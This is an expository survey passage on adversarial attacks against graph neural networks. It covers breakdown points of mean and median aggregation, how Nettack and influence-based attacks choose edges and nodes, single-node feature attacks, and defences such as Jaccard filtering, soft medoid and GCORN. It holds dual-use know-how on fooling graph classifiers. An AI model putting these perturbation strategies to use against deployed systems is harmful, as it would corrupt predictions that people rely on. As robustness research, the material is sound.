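The breakdown point of an aggregate is the smallest share of bad inputs that can move it arbitrarily far. Chen and colleagues define it for added inputs, which suits an attacker who adds edges. If a node aggregates n values, including its own, and the attacker adds m values of any size, the breakdown point is the smallest m/(n + m) at which the added values can change the aggregate without limit.

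A single added value (m = 1) can move a weighted mean arbitrarily far if its weight is positive. A new value z with weight a contributes a × z to the result, which grows without limit as z grows. GCN gives every added neighbour a positive weight, so its breakdown point is 1/(n + 1), the lowest possible.

An attacker must add m = n bad values to n clean ones to move the median arbitrarily far. If the attacker adds n − 1 huge negative values, the median is the nth lowest of 2n − 1 values. The bad values fill only the first n − 1 places, so the median is still a clean value. With one more bad value, the median is the average of the nth and (n + 1)th values, and the nth is now bad. The breakdown point is therefore n/(2n), or 1/2. Chen and colleagues argue that no aggregate can do better, because once the bad inputs outnumber the clean ones, there is no way to tell which are bad.

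For v, n is 3, so the mean breaks down when one input in four is bad, and the median breaks down when three in six are. This is why the median in the table did not break down until the third link was added.

Chen and colleagues also consider the trimmed mean, which sorts the values, discards a fixed share α of them from each end, and averages the rest. To break it, an attacker has to control one more value than is trimmed from one end. They set α to 0.45. With their formula, this leaves only the middle one or two values for any node with ten inputs or fewer, so the trimmed mean equals the median there.

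### Why adding an edge does more harm than deleting one

Deleting neighbours cannot break down a mean, because however many an attacker removes, the plain average of those that remain lies between the smallest and largest clean values. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why additions flipped far more nodes than deletions in their one-edge test.

The exact size of each effect makes the reason clearer. Adding a value z to n values changes their average by

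(z − old average) / (n + 1)

and deleting a value y changes it by

(old average − y) / (n − 1)

Deleting a neighbour therefore moves the average more than adding one at the same distance from it. Additions can still have a larger effect because the choice of values is wider, whereas the existing neighbours in a homophilous graph are mostly close to the average already. For v, deleting u2 changes the average by (0.2 − 0.3) / 2 = −0.05, while adding w changes it by (−1.4 − 0.2) / 4 = −0.4.

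It follows that deletions should work mainly on nodes with mixed neighbourhoods, where losing one good neighbour leaves the bad ones in control.

In *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) also report that, in their experiments with equal budgets, adding a few outliers distorted the aggregation more than removing good edges did.

### How degree changes a neighbour's weight

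GCN actually weights neighbour u by 1/√(dᵤdᵥ) in v's sum, so some new links do more harm than others. After the attacker links v to w, v has degree 4 (itself, u1, u2 and w) and w has degree 3 (itself, x and v), so w's weight is 1/√12, or about 0.29. A new neighbour with degree 100 would get 1/√400, which is 0.05.

With these weights, w brings v's first-layer value to about −0.20, almost the same as with plain averaging. But if w had degree 100 and the same feature, v would stay at about 0.13. Once w has more than about a dozen links, its value of −1.4 is too small to change v's sign in this layer. *Structack* (2021) proves more generally that, under this scaling, neighbours with few links influence a node's representation more than well-connected ones.

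The weights don't change the breakdown point, since 0.05 times an unlimited value is still unlimited, but they do matter for the values that occur in real graphs. The new neighbour's weight also shrinks as v's degree grows, so it is harder to change the prediction for a well-connected target with a fixed number of links. Nettack's success against such targets is consistent with this, because its budget increased with their degree.

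### Which edges attackers choose

To get the most from each edge, an attacker should therefore look for nodes with few links. Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *DeepInsight*, reach this conclusion by writing out the margin that Nettack optimises. The degrees appear only in the denominators, so Nettack tends to connect the target to low-degree nodes. They conclude the same about Metattack, but only by treating an edge's effect on the learned weights as constant. That assumption is doubtful because most of Metattack's damage in the test on Cora-ML came from the weights the GCN learned on the altered graph.

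Such preferences can make an attack detectable. Zügner and colleagues' journal paper on Nettack, *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), described the patterns in Nettack's changes as a first step towards detecting attacks. The *DeepInsight* experiments later tested a classifier based only on structural properties such as degree. A single property was enough to recognise Nettack's attacks with more than 75 per cent accuracy.

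The new neighbours also tend to differ from the target in content. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, measured this with the Jaccard score, which is the number of words two papers share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. For one target with three links, Nettack deleted the link to a paper with a score of 0.113 and added links to two papers that shared no words with the target. Nettack could also change words, but it changed none. A gradient-based attack followed the same pattern across many targets.

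Wu and colleagues tested how much these edges mattered by deleting every edge between papers with no shared words and training the GCN on what was left. They chose 40 targets the same way as Zügner and colleagues. (They call one dataset Cora-ML, but the size they give matches Cora's.) The table shows the share of targets classified correctly after an attack.

| Dataset and attack | Without the filter | With the filter |
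|---|---|---|
| Cora, gradient sign method | 0.025 | 0.625 |
| Cora, Nettack | 0.025 | 0.600 |
| Citeseer, gradient sign method | 0.025 | 0.825 |
| Citeseer, Nettack | 0.025 | 0.775 |

On the clean graphs, the filter changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Edges between papers with nothing in common therefore caused much of the damage but contributed little to GCN's accuracy on clean graphs.

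But attackers pick dissimilar nodes only when doing so helps the attack. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) compares attacks computed separately for each of several models. One of these, GNNGuard, reduces the weight of edges between nodes with dissimilar features, and the strongest attacks on it joined nodes with very similar features. Attacks on a GCN with a Jaccard filter also had to get past the filter, yet their edges joined different classes as often as those in attacks on a plain GCN. Word overlap is therefore only a rough guide to whether a new neighbour will do harm. The preference for adding edges, by contrast, appeared for every model in the comparison.

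### Replacing the mean

Chen and colleagues set out to explain why edge attacks on a trained GCN succeed. Their argument has four premises:

1. A GCN computes each representation by aggregating a set of inputs, and adding or deleting an edge changes that set.
2. One added input can move a weighted mean arbitrarily far.
3. An attacker can find nodes that differ enough from the target's neighbours to act as outliers.
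4. If small changes to the inputs easily move the aggregate, they also easily change the model's predictions.

They conclude that GCN is vulnerable to changes in the edges because it uses a weighted mean. Premise 1 is true by construction, and premise 2 is the breakdown-point result. For premise 3, they rely on Wu and colleagues. Premise 4 is the least certain, because a learned matrix and a nonlinearity follow each aggregation and could in principle cancel the shift.

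If the argument is right, a GCN with a more robust aggregate should withstand attacks better, even if the rest of the model stays the same. Chen and colleagues tested this with the median and the trimmed mean, which they computed separately for each feature. They used Nettack as an evasion attack on 1,000 random test nodes, with budgets of one to five edges, and summarised the results in a single score:

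score = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

Here p₁ is the accuracy on the attacked nodes after one change, p₂ after two, and so on. Accuracy after more changes gets more weight. A model with no mistakes would score 15, so dividing a score by 15 gives a weighted average accuracy. The next table shows the scores under direct attacks. PubMed is a larger citation graph, with 19,717 papers, and "Jaccard filter" is the method of Wu and colleagues.

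| Dataset | GCN | Jaccard filter | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2.05 | 3.89 | 4.50 | 4.59 |
| Cora-ML | 2.95 | 4.32 | 5.51 | 5.68 |
| Citeseer | 1.98 | 3.16 | 3.56 | 3.67 |
| PubMed | 1.14 | 2.13 | 3.80 | 3.71 |

On Cora, replacing the weighted mean with the median more than doubled GCN's score under attack. This corresponds to a rise in weighted average accuracy from about 14 to about 31 per cent, so the attack still succeeded against most targets. The median did not reduce accuracy on the unattacked graph, which was 87.0 per cent, compared with 86.6 per cent for the weighted mean. Under the weaker influencer attacks, the score rose from 9.50 to 11.52.

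The median doesn't help more because the neighbourhoods are small. Every node in these graphs has at least two inputs, its own and one neighbour's, so one added bad input is always outnumbered. When the attacker could change only one edge, the median and the trimmed mean did better than all the other models under direct attack. But a second bad link can break the median for a node that began with a single link, and citation graphs have many nodes with few links.

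The experiment is not a clean test of premise 4, for two reasons. First, the median and the trimmed mean ignore GCN's degree weights, so using them also removed the extra weight that GCN gives to new neighbours with few links. A comparison with an unweighted mean would have separated the two effects. Second, Nettack chooses its edges using a surrogate model that averages, so they may not be the most damaging edges for a model that takes medians (a later section covers attacks built for robust aggregation).

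### Real features are never infinite

The breakdown point applies when a bad input can take any value. In a citation graph, the features are rows of zeros and ones, and an attacker can only link the target to nodes that exist. These limits on the inputs also limit the effect on the mean, which is a serious objection to premise 2.

If every feature in the five-node example had to lie between −1.4 and 1.4, one new input could lower v's average of 0.2 by at most 1.6 / 4 = 0.4, which is enough to flip it. If v had 100 inputs with the same average, one more could lower it by at most 1.6 / 101, or about 0.016, which is too little to flip it. The breakdown point doesn't reflect this difference, because in the formal sense a single bad input breaks down the mean in both cases.

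Geisler and colleagues concede that attacks that add edges are bounded, but argue that an attacker who wants a large effect will choose nodes with very different representations, and that aggregates with a high breakdown point usually have a smaller error under bounded attacks too. In one Nettack attack they examined, the added neighbours clustered tightly, away from the clean ones. The average had already left the region spanned by the clean neighbours when the added ones made up only about a quarter of the inputs.

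The relevant measure is the bias, which is how far the aggregate moves when a given share of its inputs is bad. In the table for v, one bad link in four moves the mean by 0.4 and the median by 0.05, so the median is far better even though all the values are finite.

Geisler and colleagues wanted an aggregate with low bias that a network could also use in training, which requires it to change smoothly with its inputs. They started from the medoid, the input whose total distance to all the others is smallest. Their soft medoid replaces this all-or-nothing choice with a weighted average, in which input i gets a weight proportional to

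exp( −(total distance from i to the other inputs) / T )

The designer chooses the temperature T. The soft medoid approaches the medoid as T goes to zero and the plain mean as T grows. The version for graph networks combines the soft medoid's weights with GCN's own.

They prove that the breakdown point is the best possible, about 1/2, for any finite T. If the clean inputs outnumber the bad ones, moving the bad ones further away increases their values in proportion to the distance but shrinks their weights exponentially, so their contribution goes to zero. Their definition has the attacker replace inputs instead of adding them, so with three inputs, two would have to be bad to cause breakdown. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) gives the same breakdown point for a later variant, the Soft Median.

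This result strengthens the objection because it covers values of T at which the soft medoid is practically a mean. In the example, adding two links to nodes with value −1.4 leaves v at about 0.15 when T = 0.2. When T = 1, v ends at about −0.05 and changes class, even though the bad inputs are a minority and the formal guarantee holds for both values of T.

Geisler and colleagues found the same thing on Cora-ML using certificates, which guarantee that no attack of up to a given number of changes can alter a prediction. The method classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph and takes a vote. The votes determine how many changes the result is certain to survive. The table gives the average number of added edges certified for correctly classified nodes. Some models use graph diffusion, which connects each node to more of its surroundings and so gives the aggregate more inputs.

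| Model | Added edges certified | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, weighted mean | 0.25 | 82.3% |
| GCN, soft medoid, T = 50 | 0.25 | 82.3% |
| Diffusion, weighted mean | 0.25 | 83.5% |
| Diffusion, median | 0.41 | 80.1% |
| Diffusion, medoid | 0.73 | 72.4% |
| Diffusion, soft medoid, T = 1 | 0.66 | 82.3% |
| Diffusion, soft medoid, T = 0.2 | 0.89 | 77.0% |

A high breakdown point does not by itself make a graph network robust. The soft medoid with T = 50 has a high breakdown point but gains no robustness from it. The median, the medoid and the two soft medoids with lower T also have high breakdown points, yet their certificates range from 0.41 to 0.89. Robustness depends on the bias that real neighbours can cause, which the breakdown point indicates only roughly.

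The central claim about the mean still holds after this correction. With diffusion in place, replacing the weighted mean with a soft medoid (T = 1) raised the certified number from 0.25 to 0.66 and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. This comparison is also cleaner than the one with the median, because the soft medoid keeps the original model's weights.

Even the best certificate covers less than one added edge on average. Certificates are conservative, so a node without one may still be safe. But Geisler and colleagues point out that when a node has very few neighbours, any robust aggregate has little data to use, and a few added edges are enough to outweigh the original ones. They also found that the models that withstood edge attacks better were generally less robust than GCN to changes in the features.

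### The separation principle for feature attacks

In *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) study an attacker who can change the features of any node but not the edges. They simplify the GCN by removing the nonlinearity, as Nettack's surrogate does. They also let the attacker change features by fractional amounts, as long as the total squared change across the graph stays within a budget γ.

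The best attack then changes every node's features in the same direction, the one that the learned weights stretch most. The size of the change at node i is proportional to √dᵢ, so well-connected nodes receive the largest changes. The resulting squared shift in the output is λ₁γ, where λ₁ depends only on the learned weights. The graph contributes a factor of exactly 1 because the largest eigenvalue of GCN's scaled adjacency matrix is 1, so averaging never enlarges a feature perturbation overall.

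The preference for high degrees differs from Nettack's because Nettack attacks a single target, while the aim here is to disturb the whole graph. Node u passes its value to each neighbour with a weight that falls as dᵤ rises, so a high-degree node is a poor choice for attacking a single target. But it also has more neighbours. If they all have the same degree d, its weights add up to about √(dᵤ/d), which grows with dᵤ. A well-connected node is therefore a good place to change features when the aim is to disturb the whole graph.

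Mafi and colleagues find that the learned weights play the main role in vulnerability when only features change, which limits how much can be blamed on averaging. Their result is not a rival explanation of edge attacks, because their derivation keeps the averaging matrix fixed and an added edge changes it. They name edge perturbations as an open problem.

Feature changes also seem less dangerous than edge changes on these graphs. Mafi and colleagues adapted their attack to single targets and tested it on 40 correctly classified papers from Cora. Changing one word of the target's own features fooled the GCN in 13.0 per cent of cases, and changing five words fooled it in 23.0 per cent. The rates for Nettack, limited to the same kind of change, were 8.0 and 19.5 per cent. In the one-edge test on Cora, adding a single edge could flip the prediction for about 80 per cent of nodes, though that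 test used different nodes and an exhaustive search, so the figures are not directly comparable.

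## How a change reaches a node through several layers

An attacker can also change a node's class by altering the features of another node. In the five-node example, lowering u1's value lowers the average computed at v, and with two layers the change reaches v by more than one route. Adding up the effects along these routes gives the size of the total effect and shows which nodes are most useful to an attacker.

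### Influence as a random walk

On the unattacked graph, a change to u1's value reaches v by two routes:

- In the first layer, v takes in a third of the change. In the second, it keeps a third of its own value. This route passes on 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of the change.
- In the first layer, u1 keeps half of the change. In the second, v takes in a third of u1's value. This route passes on 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

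Together they pass on 5/18 of the change, or about 0.278. Since v's final value is 0.183, it turns negative if u1's value drops by more than 0.66, from 0.2 to below −0.46. This moves v to class B, although its own feature and links have not changed. A smaller drop in v's own feature, of just over 0.41, would have the same effect, because v's influence on itself is larger, at 4/9.

The fraction 5/18 is also the probability that a two-step random walk from v ends at u1, if the walker at each step either stays put or moves to a neighbour, with the same chance for every option. For a general graph, let M be the matrix of single-step probabilities, so that Mⱼᵢ is 1/dⱼ if j and i are linked or are the same node, and 0 otherwise. Then [M^L]ⱼᵢ is the probability that a walk of L steps from j ends at i.

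Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, showed that this also describes a GCN with plain averaging, if one makes an assumption about its ReLU units. They measure the influence of node i on node j by the derivatives of j's final representation with respect to i's input features. By the chain rule, each derivative is a sum over all paths of L steps between the two nodes. Each path contributes its averaging weights, multiplied by entries of the learned matrices and by a 0 or 1 for each ReLU on the way, depending on whether it blocks the change or lets it through. If every path is open with the same probability ρ, the expected derivative is

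ρ × [M^L]ⱼᵢ × (W_L ⋯ W₁)

The learned matrices and ρ are the same for every pair of nodes, so only the graph determines how one node's expected influence compares with another's.

GCN's actual degree weights multiply the random-walk probability by √(dⱼ/dᵢ). This raises u1's influence on v to 0.34, so v changes class after a drop of 0.63 instead of 0.66. Xu and colleagues call the difference small, especially when the two degrees are close. It can be large when a node with few links affects a well-connected one. For example, with degrees of 2 and 32, the factor is 4.

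### When the change is large enough

A node changes class once the influence that reaches it outweighs its margin. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, turn this into an exact condition. Their attacker picks a set S of nodes and adds the same vector ε to the features of each. Under the equal-probability assumption, the expected class scores are a linear function of the features, so the lead of a wrong class k over node j's correct class y grows by

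(sum of [M^L]ⱼᵢ over the nodes i in S) × (W_k − W_y)·ε

Here W_k is the row for class k in the product of ρ and the learned matrices. Node j is misclassified when this gain exceeds its margin, measured in raw scores. Dividing by the last factor gives

sum of [M^L]ⱼᵢ over S > θⱼ, where θⱼ = marginⱼ / ((W_k − W_y)·ε)

The left side depends only on the graph and on which nodes the attacker alters. The threshold θⱼ is high if the model classified j by a wide margin, and low if the perturbation strongly favours the wrong class.

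If the attacker in the five-node example can lower values by 0.5, the threshold for v is 0.183 / 0.5, or about 0.367. Altering u1 or u2 alone contributes only 0.278, but altering both contributes 0.556, which is enough to change v's class.

This explains why influencer attacks such as Nettack's exist, but it covers only their feature changes. Adding or deleting an edge changes M itself, so the walk probabilities must be recomputed.

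### Choosing nodes without seeing the model

The next table gives the influence of each class A node in the example, and the total of its influences.

| Altered node | Influence on v | On u1 | On u2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.444 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 1.278 |
| u1 | 0.278 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.861 |
| u2 | 0.278 | 0.167 | 0.417 | 0.861 |

Lowering v's value by 0.5 moves all three nodes to class B, while the same change to u1 moves only u1. An attacker who wants to cause the most errors should therefore choose v, and can work this out from the edges alone.

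In *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Ma, Ding and Mei (2020) use this total to choose which nodes to alter. Their attacker can't see the model's parameters or predictions. The attacker can alter only a few nodes, and none with very many links, because someone who hijacks a handful of accounts is unlikely to control a celebrity's. They show that, to a first approximation, altering node i raises the expected classification loss in proportion to the node's total, given a further assumption about the labels.

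In their experiments, altering the highest-scoring nodes raised the loss a great deal but added far fewer errors than expected from that increase. The same happens in the example. Once v's value has dropped by 0.5, all three nodes are already in class B, so altering u1 as well raises the loss further without adding an error.

The threshold condition offers a way round this, but the attacker doesn't know the thresholds. Even with known thresholds, finding the best set of nodes is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known that always finds it. The 2021 paper by Ma and colleagues treats the thresholds as random numbers instead. If they are uniformly distributed, the attacker can add one node at a time, each time choosing the one that most increases

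sum over all nodes j of min( total influence on j, a )

where a is a cap. Influence beyond a counts for nothing, so the method looks for nodes that reach new parts of the graph. On an artificial graph with four communities, it spread its choices fairly evenly among them. It also lowered the accuracy of GCN, attention and jumping-knowledge networks, as the section on jumping-knowledge networks describes.

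An attacker can choose nodes this way using only the graph, but must also choose the feature change ε, which is useless if it favours the correct class. In the 2021 experiments, Ma and colleagues found the important features by training 20 GCNs of their own on each dataset. An attacker without access to the model may therefore still need labelled data or some knowledge of the subject.

### Where the equal-probability assumption is weak

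In a trained network, whether a ReLU unit is active at a given node depends on the features that reach it, and training makes units respond to particular combinations of words, so activation is not random. Two nodes with the same walk probability can therefore have very different influence on a target if the path from one runs through active units and the path from the other runs through inactive ones.

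Another difficulty is that a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, while a change large enough to flip a prediction may switch units on or off. The linear formula is then only approximate, and it may be least accurate for nodes with large margins.

The averaging also hides some influence, because paths with positive and negative weights can cancel in the expected derivative even if few of them cancel in any actual network. Xu and colleagues define influence as a sum of absolute values, which rules out such cancelling between entries, but their proof averages before taking absolute values. The proof establishes the expected derivative, which is all that the threshold condition uses.

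The direct evidence for the approximation is visual. Xu and colleagues drew heat maps of influence around individual nodes in trained GCNs, and these look much like the maps of a random walk from the same node. They did not report how large the errors are across a whole graph. The success of attacks based on walk probabilities also supports the approximation, although an attack can work with only a roughly correct ranking of the nodes.

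The method for choosing nodes treats the thresholds of different nodes as independent, which Ma and colleagues describe as unrealistic because the predictions for linked nodes tend to be correlated.

### Attacks through a single node

The example needed a large change to u1, so it doesn't show whether changing one node in a real graph can do much harm. Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*, using trained two-layer GCNs with fixed weights. For each test node, they picked one other node at random from those within its reach and changed only that node's features, using gradients to choose which ones. On Cora, the attacker could switch at most 1 per cent of the word features on or off, which is about 14, while an average paper contains about 19 words. On Citeseer, the change was not small, because the same percentage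 allows 37 changes and an average paper contains only about 33 words.

The table shows the GCN's test accuracy (%). The Twitter graph links users, whom the model has to classify as hateful or not.

| Whose features the attacker changes | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 68.5 | 78.5 | 89.1 |
| One random node within reach | 71.5 | 47.7 | 74.3 | 85.5 |
| One random node, not a neighbour | 76.5 | 61.2 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
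| The neighbour with the fewest links | 61.2 | 34.5 | 66.0 | 55.8 |
| The target itself | 53.4 | 23.4 | 46.3 | 80.1 |

A random node did moderate damage, except on Citeseer, where it did a lot. A well-chosen neighbour roughly doubled the loss of accuracy on Cora and tripled it on PubMed. On Twitter, where users have about 46 links on average, attacking through the best neighbour did far more harm than attacking the target directly. This may be because averaging over so many links gives the target's own features little weight, though a random neighbour's features also have little weight in that average.

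The random-walk account explains why the neighbour with the fewest links is a good choice. A walker who reaches such a neighbour has few other places to go, so is likely to stay there for the next step. If u1 had a degree of 10 instead of 2, and its new neighbours had no link to v, its influence on v would fall from 0.278 to 0.144. GCN's own weights favour neighbours with few links even more.

If this account is right, influences should also add up, and several attacking nodes did do more harm than one. On PubMed, accuracy fell from 74.3 per cent with one random attacker to 69.9 with two and 59.7 with five. The direction of the change also mattered. Simply removing information, by setting all of the attacking node's features to zero, did little harm and left accuracy at 77.8 per cent.

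Finkelshtein and colleagues trained eight-layer GCNs to see how the effect depends on distance. The attack weakened as the attacking node moved further from the target, and from four steps onward, accuracy hardly changed. They suggest that the unneeded layers may learn to pass on little of their input. If so, the paths through the network are not equally likely to be open, contrary to the assumption behind the random-walk result.

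The paper's results do not fully support its conclusion that one attacker can force any other node into a chosen class. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong class, attacks from a random node succeeded for only 9.1 per cent of targets on Cora and 21.6 per cent on Citeseer. Changing edges again did more damage than changing features. On Cora, changing one edge, chosen from the whole graph by its gradient, lowered accuracy to 29.7 per cent.

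Replacing the average doesn't solve this problem, and may make it worse. When a GCN used the soft medoid, the robust aggregate from the previous section, one random attacking node lowered its accuracy on Cora from 78.8 to 48.8 per cent. The plain GCN lost only 9 points. A GCN trained to withstand feature changes did better than either, falling from 79.7 to 74.4 per cent. Finkelshtein and colleagues also computed the attack for other architectures. On Cora, a graph attention network and GraphSAGE, which treats a node's own data separately from its neighbours', were about as vulnerable as the plain GCN. The graph attention network fell from 78.2 to 67.9 per cent and GraphSAGE from 78.7 to 70.7. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) was far more vulnerable, falling from 57.7 to 14.9 per cent on Cora and from 55.0 to 36.8 on PubMed, where the plain GCN lost only about 4 points.

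### Weight norms and the size of the response

The walk probabilities determine how much of a change arrives at a node, and the learned matrices determine how strongly the scores respond to it. Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, derive a limit on this response that does not need the equal-probability assumption. It follows from what happens to a change in each layer:

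1. Averaging spreads the change along the edges, with known weights.
2. Multiplying by W stretches it by at most the norm of W, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can enlarge a vector.
3. The ReLU can shrink the difference between two inputs but never enlarge it.

For L layers, this gives

shift in the output ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_L‖ × ŵ × ε

where ε limits the feature change and ŵ is the largest total weight of the walks of L − 1 steps from any node. If the norms of two matrices are 3 and 2, they can enlarge a change sixfold. If both norms are 1, they can't enlarge it at all. Abbahaddou and colleagues divide the limit by a tolerance σ to bound the probability that a perturbation within the budget shifts the output by more than σ. The bound is informative only if the result is below 1.

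They infer from ŵ that feature attacks have less effect on sparse graphs. But uneven degrees raise ŵ, and density matters only to the extent that it is correlated with uneven degrees. If every node has the same number of links, the walk weights from each node add up to exactly 1, whether each node has 2 links or 200.

A low norm also does not guarantee robust predictions. Dividing all the weights in the last layer by ten makes both the shift in the scores and the margins ten times smaller. The factor cancels in the threshold condition, so flipping a prediction takes the same change to the graph as before. To make the model more robust, training has to reduce the response to harmful changes proportionally more than it reduces the margins.

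Orthonormal matrices can help with this because they don't stretch any direction more than another. The feature attack by Mafi and colleagues, described in the previous section, exploits exactly the direction that the weights stretch most. Abbahaddou and colleagues built a GCN variant called GCORN, which moves each weight matrix towards the nearest orthonormal one whenever the network computes its output. The simplest version of the step is

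new W = W × ( I + ½(I − WᵀW) )

Applied to a single number, the step turns 0.8 into 0.944 and then 0.995, so a few repetitions bring it close to 1. The match with the theory is not exact, because the bound for feature attacks uses norms based on sums of absolute values. Such a norm can still be as high as 4 for a 16-by-16 orthonormal matrix.

The table compares accuracy (%) under three feature attacks, with the plain GCN first and GCORN second. OGBN-Arxiv is a much larger citation graph of computer-science papers.

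| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | OGBN-Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong random noise | 41.7 / 57.6 | 38.2 / 57.3 | 60.1 / 65.8 | 66.4 / 67.3 |
| Gradient-based | 54.1 / 71.1 | 52.3 / 65.6 | 66.1 / 72.3 | 67.5 / 68.1 |
| Nettack, 40 targets | 60.9 / 68.3 | 55.8 / 77.5 | 60.0 / 70.8 | 49.2 / 55.8 |

GCORN did better in every case, by 17 points under the gradient-based attack on Cora but by less than one on OGBN-Arxiv, where that attack had little effect on either model. Random noise uses no gradients, so the gains there can't come from making gradients less useful to the attacker, which can make a defence appear to work. Parseval regularisation, which also keeps the weights near orthonormal, reached 68.6 per cent under the gradient-based attack on Cora, so most of the gain there seems to come from near-orthonormality and not from how GCORN achieves it.

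These attacks could change features by fractional amounts, which doesn't correspond to adding or deleting words. The results also come from a single set of experiments. Abbahaddou's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, gives the same bounds and accuracy figures.

Abbahaddou and colleagues derive a separate bound for edge changes, which grows with the weight norms, the size of the feature table and the number of layers. GCORN also helped against these changes. After Metattack changed 10 per cent of the edges, GCORN reached 77.3 per cent on Cora and 73.7 on Citeseer, compared with 73.0 and 63.2 for the plain GCN. On PubMed it reached 71.8 per cent, well below the 84.8 reached by GNNGuard, a similarity-based defence. But Metattack chooses its edges using a linear surrogate of the plain GCN, so an attack built for GCORN might do more damage.

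## Column networks and attacks that transfer

Nettack and Metattack both use a simplified GCN to choose their changes to the graph. Their developers also tested the altered graphs on column networks, which keep a node's own data separate from its neighbours' data. Column networks usually lost less accuracy than the GCN. Either their design protects them, or the attacks work less well on them because the changes were chosen using a different model.

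### A separate path for the node's own state

Pham, Tran and colleagues (2016), in *Column Networks for Collective Classification*, gave every node its own stack of layers, called a column after the columns of neurons in the brain's cortex. Each layer takes the plain average of the neighbours' current states, without the node's own state, and then computes

candidate = g( b + W × own state + V × neighbour mean )

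gate = sigmoid( b′ + W′ × own state + V′ × neighbour mean )

new state = gate × candidate + (1 − gate) × own state

Training sets the matrices W, V, W′ and V′ and the constants b and b′, and g is a ReLU. A GCN applies one matrix to everything and fixes the balance between a node and its neighbours by counting links. A column network has W for the node and V for the neighbours, so it can learn to rely more on either. (If a graph has several kinds of link, each kind gets its own V.)

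The sigmoid turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 leaves the old state almost unchanged, and a gate near 1 replaces it with the candidate. Information can therefore pass through many layers without being lost. Pham and colleagues tried up to 30 layers, all sharing the same weights.

One test of column networks was to predict which items in a software project would run late. Most of the network's performance came from each node's own data. The network reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 71.9, and the same network without links reached 66.8.

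Because the network still averages over neighbours, one extreme neighbour can move the mean arbitrarily far. The gate never closes completely, so an attacker who can set feature values without limit could push the new state as far as necessary, unless the learned gate happened to close in exactly the direction of the attack.

### One added edge in a column network

In the five-node example, v's neighbours have a mean of 0.25. After the attacker links v to w, the mean falls to (0.2 + 0.3 − 1.4) / 3 = −0.3. The average that includes v itself shifts less, from 0.2 to −0.2, because v's own 0.1 dilutes w's value.

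Suppose the network weights v's own state and the neighbour mean at 0.5 each, and leave out b and the ReLU. The candidate is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = −0.1, and the new state is

gate × (−0.1) + (1 − gate) × 0.1 = 0.1 − 0.2 × gate

So v changes class in this layer only if the gate gives the candidate more than half the weight.

A second layer makes v easier to flip. If every node has the same gate in both layers, w is still strongly negative after the first layer and pulls v down again. With a gate of 0.4, v is 0.02 after one layer and about −0.04 after two. Over two layers, any gate above about 0.28 flips v.

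The attacker's link also changes the gate, because the gate depends on the neighbour mean. If the gate is the sigmoid of −2 times the neighbour mean, the link to w raises it from 0.38 to 0.65, and v changes class in the first layer. With +2 instead of −2, the link lowers the gate from 0.62 to 0.35, and v stays in class A in that layer. Training favours whichever gate fits the labelled nodes, which may not be the one that resists false links.

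### Why an attack on one model can harm another

A perturbation transfers when it succeeds against a model other than the one the attacker computed it for. Zügner and colleagues point out that even Nettack's results on the GCN test transfer, because the attack optimises only against the linear surrogate.

Attacks on a GCN should transfer to any model that averages over neighbours. Nettack typically links the target to a node whose features suggest a wrong class. A column network learns from the same features and labels as the GCN, so it should associate roughly the same words with the same classes. The new neighbour then pushes both models' predictions towards that wrong class.

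The size of the effect can differ, though. A column network's first layer gives no extra weight to neighbours with few links, so some of the changes Nettack selects are probably not the most effective ones against this model.

DeepWalk is a harder test of transfer because it has no layers that average over neighbours and uses no node features. It generates random walks through the graph, then learns a vector for each node with a method developed for language, treating the walks as sentences and the nodes as words. A logistic regression then predicts each node's class from its vector.

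### Results for Nettack and Metattack

The next table gives the share of targets classified correctly after retraining on the altered graph. "Cora" is Cora-ML, and DeepWalk received only the edge changes.

| Attack | Column network: Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | DeepWalk: Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Random edges to other classes | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
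| Fast gradient sign method | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Nettack, influencer | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

Nettack transfers to column networks. On the two citation graphs, the column network misclassified at least four in five targets, though the GCN did worse, classifying only 1% and 2% correctly. The column network was also less accurate before the attack, partly because Zügner and colleagues had picked targets that the linear surrogate classified correctly, which favours models similar to the surrogate.

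On PolBlogs, the column network still classified 47% of the targets correctly, but random guessing would get about half right because there are only two classes. The GCN classified only 6% correctly, which means the attack consistently pushed it towards the wrong class. The column network's predictions may instead have become uninformative.

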